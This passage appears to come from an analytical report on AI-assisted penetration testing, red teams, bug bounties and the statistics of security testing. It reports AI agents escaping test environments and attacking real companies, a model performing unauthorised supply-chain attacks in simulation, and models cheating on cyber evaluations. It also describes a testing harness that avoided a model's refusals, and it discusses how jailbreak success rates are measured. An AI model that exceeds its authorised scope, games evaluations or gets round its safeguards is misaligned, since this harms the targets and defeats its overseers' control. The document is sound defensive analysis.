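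A model needs only one working route to complete a range, so 12 successes out of 12 don't show how many weaknesses GPT-6.2 Astra would list in a penetration test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives better evidence of breadth. On FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86, far more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 but still fewer than half.

AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for faulty settings in a staging copy of their cloud research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. Because the staff knew the platform and worked alongside the models, the exercise doesn't show what the models would have found on their own.

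### Services that companies can use

Larkspur can use an existing agent instead of building one. AWS Security Agent, generally available since March 2026, tests a customer's applications on request. According to Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps*, it reads the source code, design diagrams and documentation, looks for flaws, tries to exploit them and works out how they combine. This process resembles a white-box test followed by a check of each finding.

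A vice-president at Amazon, which sells the service, claims that it cuts a penetration test from between two and six weeks to one or two days. It is unclear from the claim whether the weeks include time spent agreeing the scope and waiting for a tester, or whether the service finds the same flaws as human testers. Larkspur could check the second point cheaply by running the service on a version of its product that people have already tested and comparing the two lists of flaws.

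The speed is useful even if the agent misses more than a person would. Larkspur changes its software every week but can probably afford a human test only once a year, so an agent that runs after each major change could find a new flaw months earlier.

Security firms that run their own agents need a model that will help them carry out attacks. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards against this because OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical", the highest level on its scale. OpenAI offers a version that refuses fewer security requests through Daybreak, its programme for approved security users. According to Thesis9, OpenAI says it vets applicants and monitors how they use the model. The version available to approved firms is probably closer to the one AISI tested than the public version is.

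Programmes like Daybreak rely on other people being unable to get the same help, which ARTEMIS gives reason to doubt. Claude Code refused to test the university's network, but ARTEMIS used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, without any refusals. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the surrounding software and its prompts. Developers have since strengthened their safeguards, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can enforce vetting or monitoring on it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that such models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of the Astra models during 2027.

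The same objection applies to publishing a free testing agent, because criminals can download it too. Lin and colleagues argue that releasing ARTEMIS adds little risk, since other tools exist and new ones are easy to build, and that it helps defenders who can't afford commercial products. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. Some of the attackers used agent software originally designed for red teaming, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC said the software exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers nothing they couldn't already obtain, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The lack of new capabilities partly supports the case for release, but faster attacks leave companies less time to fix old flaws.

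### What still needs a person

A person has to authorise the test, set its limits and be able to stop it. In the university study, the researcher watching each agent could kill the process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection, while a member of the IT staff watched the network. No agent went outside the test's scope. Greater skill doesn't make an agent more obedient, though companies may want to drop this supervision as agents improve. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people install) more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models had. Outside simulations, agents from several developers had already left their test environments and broken into real companies.

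Somebody who knows the business also has to judge the findings. A checker can confirm that anyone on the internet can open a folder of Larkspur's documents, but it may lack the context to recognize that the folder contains help pages meant for the public. It could also miss a real leak, such as a harmless-looking list of invoice numbers that reveals how many customers Larkspur lost last month. An agent may also reach its goal in a way that makes the result meaningless. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations in July, so an engineer should read the record of an important finding as well as the agent's summary.

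The published tests hardly cover attacks on people. Lin and colleagues prohibited phishing and other deception, and Zero Energy had no users to deceive. A model can write a convincing email, but a red team also has to decide which employees are fair to target and when to stop. If an employee becomes distressed during a phone call, a human tester can end the call and explain the exercise.

These tests also don't show whether an agent can avoid defenders. The university's staff let suspicious actions through, and none of AISI's ranges had a security team. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for future evaluations to include active defenders. Until there are such results, Larkspur shouldn't assume that because its SOC quickly detects an agent, it would also catch a careful human red team. It can still use the agent to repeat known techniques in a purple-team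 exercise, where stealth isn't needed.

People also have to check the clean-up. RAND observed one AI model using the progress a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. If Larkspur tests its staging account with two agents in turn, its engineers should restore the account between tests. Otherwise the second agent may get in through an account the first one created, and Larkspur will spend a day looking for a flaw in its own software.

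## How large technology companies test continuously and repair what they find

Larkspur has one product to test, but its cloud provider runs thousands of services, and engineers change many of them every day. Suppose the provider has 3,000 services and a penetration test of one takes two people two weeks. Testing each service once a year would take 12,000 person-weeks, or about 260 full-time testers. Engineers would probably have changed a service again by the time the testers reported on it.

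AI has made finding vulnerabilities much faster. Google continuously scans the code of Search, Android, Google Cloud and other products, which contain tens of thousands of packages. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Betz (2026) estimates that a team using several AI models can find thousands of vulnerabilities in hours, a task that would have taken a good team months or years in 2025. Betz is head of security at Google Cloud, which sells such tools, but other companies report a similar change. Companies are now short of people who can check the findings, decide which ones matter and fix them.

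### Who tests what

A central red team attacks the company as a whole. It can follow a path from an employee's laptop through the build service to customer data, which a product team would miss because it is responsible for only one part of that path. But a central red team can run only a few exercises a year, and most services will never be included in one.

Testers who work on a single product know its code and its history. Betz finds that scans work best when they combine an expert in the product, a good harness (the software that directs the model) and a capable model. If a company can have only two of these, he recommends the expert and the harness. He gives no measurements, but ARTEMIS did better than Codex with the same model, which supports his view that the harness matters.

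Outside firms, such as SpecterOps at OpenAI, bring people who don't share the staff's assumptions. But when several companies use the same supplier, its mistakes affect all of them, as Irregular's clients learned.

Bug bounties add hundreds of outside testers, and automated tests repeat known attacks whenever the code changes. Neither replaces the red team, because bounty hunters aren't allowed to phish employees and automated tests usually check for mistakes that somebody has already made.

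### Choosing what to test first

Google starts with code that outsiders can reach and that would do the most damage if it failed. Betz gives two examples: BoringSSL, Google's encryption library, and gVisor, which isolates programs from the machine they run on. A moderate flaw in either could matter more than a severe one in an internal room-booking tool.

Betz advises starting vulnerability work with the foundational code, because so much else depends on it. This reverses the usual order, in which engineers first try a change where a mistake would do the least harm. A bad repair to an encryption library could break every product that uses it, so the advice is safe only for a company that can quickly undo a change, as Google says it can.

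A company can also reduce how much it has to test. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company has shut down 1.4 million unused applications and removed public access from more than 732,000 resources. Larkspur's old newsletter application was a small example of the same problem.

Red teams usually choose an attacker to imitate before they choose a system to test. In *Hacking Google*, Friedli lists choosing which attackers to imitate as one of the challenges of running an internal team. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) write in *How Google Does It* that Google's AI Red Team first decides who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, and then works out how they would get it. The team uses recent research and reports on real attacks to separate practical attacks from those still theoretical.

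### Amazon's Autonomous Threat Analysis

When Larkspur's defender wrote a rule to detect new application secrets, she tested it on old logs and had the attacker try to evade it. Amazon has automated this kind of work with a system called Autonomous Threat Analysis (ATA). Engineers built the first version in 48 hours at an internal hackathon in August 2024. That version found a loophole in one of Amazon's detection rules and wrote a better rule.

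Amazon describes ATA as a graph of specialised AI agents, in which the output of one agent becomes the input of the next. A typical run goes like this:

1. Red-team agents write variations of an attack technique and run the commands on test machines. If a command fails, the agent studies the error and tries again, and it usually succeeds within three further attempts.
2. The test machines record the activity in their logs, as real machines would.
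3. Blue-team agents search the logs to see which variations the existing rules caught, and calculate the rules' precision and recall.
4. If the rules missed something, blue-team agents write a new or improved rule and test it.
5. A person decides whether the rule goes into production.

The test machines are part of temporary environments that imitate Amazon's code and production systems. Amazon keeps these environments separate from its operations and its customers' data, and says they therefore pose "zero risk" to operations. That claim is too strong for any sandbox, given how many sandboxes failed in 2026.

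The logs protect Amazon against agents that invent results. If an agent reports that it ran a command, the logs must contain an entry with a time and a machine name. This check would expose a command that never ran, but it may not expose an agent that misreads the result of a command that did run, as ARTEMIS did when it took failed logins for successful ones.

ATA runs 10 to 30 variations at once, and testing a single rule takes one to three hours. In one trial, the agents carried out an attack that included reconnaissance, exploitation and lateral movement, and found two opportunities for new detections in under an hour. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon details internal ATA cybersecurity automation system* (2025) adds that the system can test more than 200 techniques in 90 minutes. The article presents ATA mainly as a way to find and fix vulnerabilities, but the results Amazon itself reports are about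 detection rules. A better rule helps defenders detect when someone is exploiting a weakness, but the weakness itself may still need repair.

Amazon's main example is the reverse shell. Companies usually block connections from the internet to their internal machines but allow many outgoing connections. An intruder who can run one command on a machine can therefore make it connect to the intruder's server and wait for more commands. Python is convenient for this because it is already installed on so many machines. An intruder can also disguise the command in many ways, so a rule that matches particular words will miss some versions.

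ATA's red-team agents wrote and successfully ran 37 variations of the reverse shell. Amazon used the results to plan a closer test of its rule for Python reverse shells. For that test, ATA generated 64 variants and developed an improved rule. Amazon tried the new rule on those variants and on one hour of audit data from its production systems. The rule caught every variant and raised no false alarms, giving it a score of 1.00 for both precision and recall. Amazon reports that several independent runs produced consistent improvements.

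Amazon also says ATA has cut the whole process from weeks of manual work to about four hours, a reduction of 96%. Those figures imply the manual process took about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, which is plausible. Amazon doesn't say how it measured the manual work or whether the four hours include waiting for a person's approval.

### Why the perfect score is a narrow result

The recall of 1.00 applies to attacks that ATA generated. The same system wrote the variants and the rule, so if the attacking agents didn't produce a disguise, the defending agents probably didn't account for it either. Judging by Amazon's account, ATA also seems to have had the 64 test variants when it developed the rule, and a rule can do well on the examples it was built around but badly on others.

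Even a perfect score on independent examples would leave some doubt. A rule that catches 95.4% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching 64 in a row:

0.954⁶⁴ ≈ 0.05

The true recall could be as low as about 95% even if the variants had been a random sample of all Python reverse shells. They weren't, and an intruder who knows that defenders look for reverse shells will choose an unusual one.

One hour of production data is also a short test for false alarms. If a rule raises an average of three false alarms an hour, at random times, the chance of an hour with none is e⁻³, or about 5%. A single quiet hour therefore can't rule out 72 false alarms a day. Amazon's size makes the result more useful, because an hour of its data may contain more activity than Larkspur produces in a year. But the hour may not have included a nightly backup or a script that engineers use once a month.

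The precision would also fall in daily use because real attacks are rare. With one false alarm a week and one real reverse shell a year, it would be about 2%, though one alert a week takes little time to check.

A stronger test would use attacks from people who had never seen the rule. Microsoft did something similar with MDASH, a scanner in which more than 100 AI agents look for flaws in code, debate them and try to prove that an attacker could use them. *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH found all 21 flaws that staff had planted in a private test program, with no false alarms. When Microsoft ran it against five years of confirmed vulnerabilities in two Windows components, it found 96% of them in one component and 100% in the other.

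Those older flaws are better evidence than the planted ones, because nobody had created them to test the scanner. But the models may have learned about some of them in training, and two components are a small part of Windows. MDASH also does a different job from ATA, so the scores don't show which system is better.

### Google's red teams

Google has a traditional red team and a separate AI Red Team, and the two often work together. For example, the AI Red Team may need access to an internal system before it can poison a model's training data, and the traditional team can break in and provide that access. Working together lets them imitate a real attacker who has both skills and uses whichever is easier.

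The teams may attack almost anything that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. They may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and they may not touch real customer data even when they find a way to reach it. Instead, they attack accounts they have created for the purpose. They log everything they do, and after an exercise they compare the log with what the defenders noticed. The teams responsible for the affected systems receive the results as an "attack narrative", which describes how the attack unfolded.

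In August 2026 the head of these teams proposed a change in how they work. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, argues that defenders' biggest blind spot is now attackers who use AI agents. He expects ransomware gangs to adopt agents first, because they attack many organisations and can tolerate mistakes. Spies with a single valuable target have more to lose if an unpredictable agent gives them away.

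Fabian wants red teams to build their own attacking agents so that defenders can practise against them. He advises against building a complete system at once. For example, a red team might begin an exercise with a stolen laptop, do most of the work by hand, and write one subagent that searches the laptop for saved passwords. In the next exercise, the team could reuse that subagent and add another that moves from one machine to the next. After several exercises, an orchestrator could connect the subagents so that they can carry out a whole attack.

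This order is sensible because each part is useful before the rest exists, and people can watch it work during an ordinary exercise. The parts also need to be much more reliable when combined than when used alone. If five subagents each succeed 90% of the time, and each depends on the one before, the complete attack succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

The agents could help answer three questions that Fabian raises about defenders:

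- Can they tell an attacker's agent from the agents that employees use for their normal work?
- Do alerts arrive nearly in real time?
- Do automatic responses have to wait for a person?

The last may be the most urgent. Fabian warns that an agent can often reach its goal before an analyst has read the alert, and in that case a faster analyst won't help much. The company would need to let software suspend accounts automatically and accept that it will sometimes lock out an innocent employee.

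Fabian acknowledges that there is little evidence about the agents that real attackers are building. Google's imitation would therefore rely partly on guesses, and defenders could learn to catch little besides Google's agent. The federal agency that CISA tested had this problem with its internal red teams. Fabian also doesn't discuss how to keep the agent within its scope, although Gemini had already broken into real companies in May. Separate modules should make the agent easier to control, since each can have credentials for only its own task.

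### How Microsoft's approach differs

ATA mostly checks whether Amazon would notice an attack. Microsoft has built a multi-agent system that looks for ways into a cloud service. It adds the service's identity settings, network layout and runtime state to MDASH's search of the source code, so it can find an attack path that combines a minor bug, an identity with too many permissions and an open network connection. A tool that checks only one of these would miss that path.

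According to Microsoft, its security engineers have confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings, which is high precision if they checked carefully. Microsoft doesn't say how many findings there were, how many were serious, or how many weaknesses the system missed. The company still calls penetration testing and manual code review essential, and a separate team tests its AI products, including the 100 described earlier.

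Microsoft has also added more than 100 detections in a year, for a total of over 350. It is moving from rules that detect known tools to rules that detect unusual behaviour, as CISA recommended to the federal agency. Amazon's experience suggests that the next step is to have agents attack each of those rules.

### Bug bounties and the surge of AI-assisted reports

Google and Microsoft each pay outsiders millions of dollars a year for reporting vulnerabilities. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid more than $17 million in rewards in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that there were 747 recipients and that they received $890,000 for finding flaws in AI products.

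A company can direct bounty hunters to a chosen subject by inviting some of them to an event on it. A Google event on cloud products in June 2025 brought 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 per report. An event on AI in April brought just over 70 reports and about $400,000 in rewards, or less than half as much per report. Microsoft runs similar events. According to WindPress' *Zero Day Quest 2026*, participants in one helped find and fix more than 80 high-impact flaws in Microsoft's cloud and AI products.

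Microsoft's programme has grown quickly. The figures for the year to June 2025 come from Microsoft (2025) and Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months*, and those for the following year from eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026):

| | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
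| Eligible reports | 1,469 | 2,531 |
| Researchers paid | 344 | 562 |
| Total rewards | $17 million | Over $20 million |
| Average per report | About $11,600 | About $7,900 |
| Average per researcher | About $49,000 | About $35,000 |

Reports rose by 72% and rewards by about 18%. eSecurity Planet attributes a sharp rise in the second half of the year to AI, and suggests that simpler reports partly explain the lower average reward. Microsoft also began to pay for flaws outside its older programmes, including some in other companies' code. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* puts the totals for this change at more than 300 reports and $800,000 in rewards, or roughly $2,700 a report, which would also lower the average.

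Google has had more trouble with false reports. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that Google warned in March 2026 of a surge in AI-generated submissions, some of which described bugs that didn't exist. On October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. Google promises an update in the first quarter of 2027 and is directing researchers to its other programmes in the meantime.

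The problem extends beyond Google. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who report flaws in widely used open-source software, also paused new submissions, SecurityWeek reports. A false report can take almost no effort to send and an hour for an engineer to check. If one report in 20 is valid, the company spends 20 hours checking reports for each real flaw.

Google has tried to shift some of the work of checking reports to the people who send them. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as now preferring short reports that contain a reproducer, a file or program that triggers the flaw. A machine can run the reproducer and discard the report if nothing happens. This may also exclude some honest researchers who notice a real weakness but can't build a working demonstration. That seems acceptable for a programme that would otherwise have to close.

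AI has also increased the number of real flaws that companies find. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, reports 1,093 fixes in Microsoft's November release and more than 1,400 in October's. A year earlier Microsoft averaged about 100 a month. In May, Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) explained that AI was finding more problems, mostly of familiar kinds, in code its engineers had already studied closely. Microsoft uses automation to check whether a reported flaw is reproducible and how serious it is before sending it to engineers. The company said in May that it had not changed its criteria for what needs a fix.

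Attackers don't seem to be using many more of these flaws. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft vulnerabilities by the end of November, 4.7 times as many as in 2025. Microsoft had marked 21 of them as exploited, against 23 the year before. Most of the additional flaws may be hard to use, or Microsoft may have fixed them before anybody else found them. Some exploitation goes unnoticed for months, so the count of exploited flaws for 2026 could still rise. Even so, the figures show why customers should not judge the danger by the number of flaws fixed in a monthly release.

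### From finding to repair

Suppose a tester at Larkspur's cloud provider discovers that password-reset links for the billing console can be used twice. Anyone who finds a used link in an old email can take over the account.

Somebody first has to reproduce the flaw. Betz recommends using a different agent or model from the one that found it, and recording confidence as well as severity. A suspected critical flaw that nobody has triggered deserves prompt investigation, but probably not an emergency repair. In this case, a second tester opens the same link twice and gets in. They rate the flaw as high severity because an intruder needs access to an old email but can then control everything the account pays for.

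The provider then has to find the team that can change the code. This is hard in a company with thousands of services, some of them written by people who have left. Google tracks every vulnerability from discovery to resolution in one central system and sets repair deadlines for each product.

The owner looks for the root cause and finds that the console records a link's use only in the data centre that handled the request. If the second request goes to another data centre, the link works again. Making links expire after ten minutes would reduce the danger but would not fix the mistake.

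The next step is variant analysis, a search for the same mistake elsewhere. The console creates its links with a shared library that eleven other services also use, including one that invites new administrators to a customer's account. Another team made the same error in its own version, which is written in a different programming language, so a search for the library's name would miss it. According to SiliconANGLE, the main difficulty of variant analysis is that the same flaw can look quite different from one program to the next. An AI model that can compare what two programs do, rather than the words in their code, is well suited to the work.

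The engineers change the library so that every data centre checks one shared record. They release the change to a few services first and keep the old version ready, because a fault in the shared record could stop every customer from resetting a password. Google uses AI to write many of its patches, but people review them.

The original tester then repeats the attack. He also tests the repair by opening the link in two data centres at the same time, in case both check the record before either has updated it. The Michigan students exploited this kind of gap between checking a value and using it in the 1970s. Google uses AI agents to confirm that patches work, because it has too many patches for people to check.

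Finally, the engineers write a regression test, which runs automatically whenever somebody changes the library and opens the same link in two data centres. The provider also searches its old logs for links that worked twice. If it finds any, it has to investigate an intrusion as well as fix the flaw.

### How long repairs take

Many companies never finish repairing what their tests find. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) analysed more than 16,000 penetration tests by the testing firm Cobalt over ten years. The median time to resolve a serious finding fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2024, but clients had resolved only 69% of serious findings and 48% of all findings.

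Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* updates some of these figures, and Cobalt's *Top 15 statistics 2026 State of Pentesting Report* gives others from the same study. CyberScoop reports the findings of a separate Verizon study of how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with vulnerabilities that CISA lists as already exploited.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
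|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to resolve serious findings | 37 days (2024) | 39 days for the median organisation (2026 report) | Cyentia Institute, Cobalt |
| Serious findings in AI products that clients resolved | 21% (2025 report) | 38% (2026 report) | Cyentia Institute |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that organisations fully fixed | 38% (2024) | 26% (2025) | CyberScoop |
| Median time to fix an exploited vulnerability fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) | CyberScoop |

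The 39-day figure describes the median organisation, so the change from 37 days doesn't show that repairs have slowed. Verizon's figures do show a decline, but they mostly concern a different task, since an organisation can usually fix a listed vulnerability by installing an update that somebody else has written. It still has to find every affected machine and restart it at a time that suits the business, and the number of updates is growing.

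AI products have the lowest repair rate of any type that Cobalt tests, even after the improvement. The 2025 report rated 32% of the findings in AI products as serious, compared with 13% across all tests. A company can't fix a model's tendency to obey injected instructions the way it fixes a faulty library, and may have to wait for the model's supplier. Fixing some of these findings probably requires changing the surrounding product, as Larkspur did with its invoice search.

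None of these figures shows how quickly the largest technology companies repair their own services. Cyentia found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 61 days to fix serious findings, against 27 days for those with 100 or fewer. Google and Microsoft employ far more than 5,000 people, but they also have much better tools than most of Cobalt's clients. Microsoft says it has fixed more than 550,000 critical and high-risk vulnerabilities in open-source code and automatically patches about 3 million container vulnerabilities a month, but it doesn't say how long they had been open. Betz doesn't publish Google's deadlines or say how often its teams meet them.

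At their best, large companies repair flaws much faster than any of the medians. Three days after Mollema reported the faulty check in Entra ID, Microsoft corrected it for every customer at once, which it could do because it runs the service itself. When Microsoft repairs Windows, the flaw remains on each customer's machines until the customer installs the update, and in the meantime attackers can study the update to learn what it fixed.

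Managers may not know how slow their own company is at making repairs. In Cyentia's 2026 survey, 57% of top executives said that their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. Cobalt notes that companies often set a seven-day deadline, but the median organisation takes more than five times as long. Larkspur's chief executive could find out how long her own company takes by asking when each serious finding from the past year was opened and closed, and which are still open.

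## What the results of a test measure

A fall in the number of flaws found in penetration tests does not by itself show that security has improved. Suppose testers found 14 flaws in a company's product last year and 8 this year. The product may have become more secure, but the number would also have fallen if this year's testers were less skilled, had fewer days or had a smaller part of the product to attack.

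### What each number describes

Companies summarise a test with at least six kinds of number. Some measure the product, and others measure the defenders or what the company did afterwards. Most also depend on the testers.

| Measure | What it describes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | The product, as these testers saw it | Testers can report one mistake on five pages as five flaws |
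| Goals reached | Whether this team could reach this target | An easy goal favours the testers and a narrow scope favours the company |
| Time to detect and contain | The defenders | The average leaves out attacks that nobody detected |
| Share of ATT&CK techniques detected | The detection rules | A rule that catches one form of a technique can count as covering all of them |
| Attack success rate | An AI product's response to a set of attacks | The rate depends on which attacks the testers chose and how often they tried |
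| Repair rate | What the company did after the test | Fixing only the easy findings raises the rate |

Suppose Larkspur's SOC detected three of the red team's ten actions last year, with a median detection time of 12 minutes. This year it detected eight, with a median of 40 minutes. The median rose only because the SOC now catches difficult actions that it used to miss. Larkspur should report the two numbers together. It should also say which stage of the attack they cover, since the water utility that CISA tested isolated three computers within 20 minutes but later lost control of its whole domain.

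Repair rates have a similar problem. If Larkspur fixes 40 of 50 findings, its rate is 80%, even if the 10 it left open are the only serious ones. It can raise the rate further by recording a flaw as an "accepted risk" and closing the entry.

People also change their behaviour when a number affects their pay. A head of security who earns a bonus when the count of flaws falls has a reason to hire a weaker testing firm, and testers who are paid for each flaw have a reason to report one mistake as several.

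### No successes in 30 attempts

A tester tries 30 times to make Larkspur's assistant reveal another customer's invoice, and fails every time. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The usual standard, 95% confidence, rules out any value of p that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. The highest value it allows is therefore:

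(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If an attack fails in all 30 attempts, it could still work nearly 10% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives roughly this upper limit. To lower the limit to 1%, the tester would need about 300 failures and no successes.

Even 1% is a high rate if the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

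1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

After 392 attempts it is 98%. Larkspur could make the attack much harder by suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests, although a fraudster might open more accounts.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are usually related. Suppose Larkspur's tester writes 20 versions of an attack, tries each one 50 times and never succeeds. If the 1,000 attempts were independent, the highest plausible success rate would be 0.3%. But if each version either always works or never does, repeating it adds no information, so the tester has only 20 independent results and the limit is about 14%. The right limit is probably somewhere in between. Neither figure covers kinds of attack that the tester didn't think of.

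The same average success rate can reflect very different risks. If every version of an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who repeats any of them 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If one version in 100 always works and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but an attacker who tries each version once is certain to get in. A report should therefore give the success rate for each version as well as the average.

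### Comparing attack success rates

Different ways of counting attempts can make one attack look far better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The study generated 392 responses to each request with the first method and judged the most promising one, but generated only a single response at the end with the second, so the rates don't show which method is better.

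Repeating a plain request many times can succeed nearly as often as a clever attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to one of Meta's older models, Llama 2 7B Chat, without any jailbreak. They set the model to choose its words more randomly than usual and tried each request 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaks, the best had reached 88% on the same model. The two evaluations used slightly different judges, so the five-point gap means little.

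The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes affect the rate too. If a is the true success rate, the judge will on average report:

a × (share of real successes it recognises) + (1 − a) × (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed exactly half the time on each of two products, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rates are 60% for one product and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

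As with the SOC's alerts, the judge's mistakes matter more when real successes are rare. If 1% of attempts succeed, and the judge counts all of them but also wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, the reported success rate will be about 3%, and about two-thirds of the reported successes will be false. Larkspur's planted invoice avoids most of these errors.

Some tests also count harmless behaviour as a failure. One of the 160 requests was for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers it has probably done nothing wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the set's political category clearly violated OpenAI's policy.

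### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Larkspur wants to know how many flaws its testers missed. It can estimate this by having two testers examine the same product separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flaws.

The second tester found 6 of the first tester's 12 flaws, or half. If she also found half of all the flaws in the product, there must be 20:

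N ≈ (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

About four flaws therefore remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and then count how many animals in the next catch have tags. A high proportion of tagged animals suggests a small population.

With such short lists, the answer is very sensitive to the overlap. If the testers had 5 flaws in common, the estimate would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17. The method also makes several assumptions:

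- The product doesn't change between the two tests.
- The testers work independently.
- Within each test, every flaw is equally easy to find.
- Somebody can tell when two reports describe the same flaw.

The third assumption almost never holds. Suppose the product has 40 flaws, of which 6 are so obvious that every competent tester finds them. The first tester also finds 6 of the 34 hard flaws, and the second finds 4. If they find the hard flaws at random, there is a 44% chance that they find none of the same ones. In that case, their lists would share only the 6 obvious flaws, and the formula would again give 20, half the true number.

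Other mistakes raise the estimate. If one tester concentrates on the website and the other on the cloud accounts, they might find only 2 flaws in common, which gives an estimate of 60. The estimate also rises if the testers describe the same flaw so differently that nobody notices the match. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that ecologists have this problem with genetic samples. An error in reading a sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, so the population looks larger than it is.

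A large experiment with AI testers gives a way to check the formula. For *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of a model and its surrounding software on one company's code, twice each. The runs found 265 different security flaws in total. The best combination used the model GLM-5.3, which found an average of 121 flaws per run and 160 over both runs. Its two lists therefore had 82 flaws in common (2 × 121 − 160), and the formula gives at most 179:

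(121 × 121) ÷ 82 ≈ 179

This figure is at least 86 too low. Two runs of the same model tend to find and miss the same flaws, so their results look more complete than they are. The full number may also be higher than 265, since other runs in the project found 65 more confirmed faults, counting both security flaws and ordinary bugs.

Repeating a scan can't reveal flaws that the scanner never looks for. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical AI scans of an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. The scans produced 243 different findings, and any three scans together included about 76% of these on average. But people later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version, and the scanner's first stage passed only five of them to the AI, so more scans would not find the other 16.

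Nothing in the estimate shows when its assumptions have failed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used a similar method to count actions by AI agents that were missing from their logs. With two activity logs and a record of the system's final state, the 95% range included the true number in 269 of the 277 runs he kept. Without the record of the final state, it did so in only 10, because he had deliberately interrupted both logs at the same time. In a separate simulation, he made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The share of ranges that included the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the ranges looked almost as narrow as before.

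Larkspur would therefore learn more from a second tester who works differently, such as a person who reads the code after an AI agent has attacked the running product. The estimate of 20 is rough, and probably too low if the testers have similar training and tools. It will also go out of date quickly if engineers keep adding code, as *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) points out.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* also describes planting flaws to measure how many the testers catch. If Larkspur hides ten flaws in a staging copy and the testers find seven, they may also have found about 70% of the real flaws. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, but engineers tend to plant the kinds of mistakes they already know about.

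The statistics are sounder for fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of partly random inputs. *STADS* (2018) borrows another formula from ecology to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new:

number of behaviours seen exactly once ÷ number of inputs

If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 50 behaviours have appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next input will produce a new behaviour is about 0.005%. This estimate suits a fuzzer that keeps generating inputs in the same way, but not human testers, who change their approach as they learn. It also doesn't cover flaws that the fuzzer can't reach.

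There may be no meaningful total of undiscovered flaws to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply is effectively unlimited. He relies partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide for every program whether it has a particular kind of behaviour, such as leaking a password. He concludes that companies should put more effort into installing fixes quickly and building systems that can survive an attack.

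His practical advice is sound, but the theorem doesn't show that every product has an endless supply of flaws that an attacker could find and use. The evidence on real software is mixed. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's abilities in vulnerability research, one study of mature software found no clear sign that the flaws were running out, while another found that flaws declined in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. The review also cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities each year. If that is right, fixing the flaws that Larkspur's testers find will often leave in place the ones an attacker already knows about.

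### When two tests are comparable

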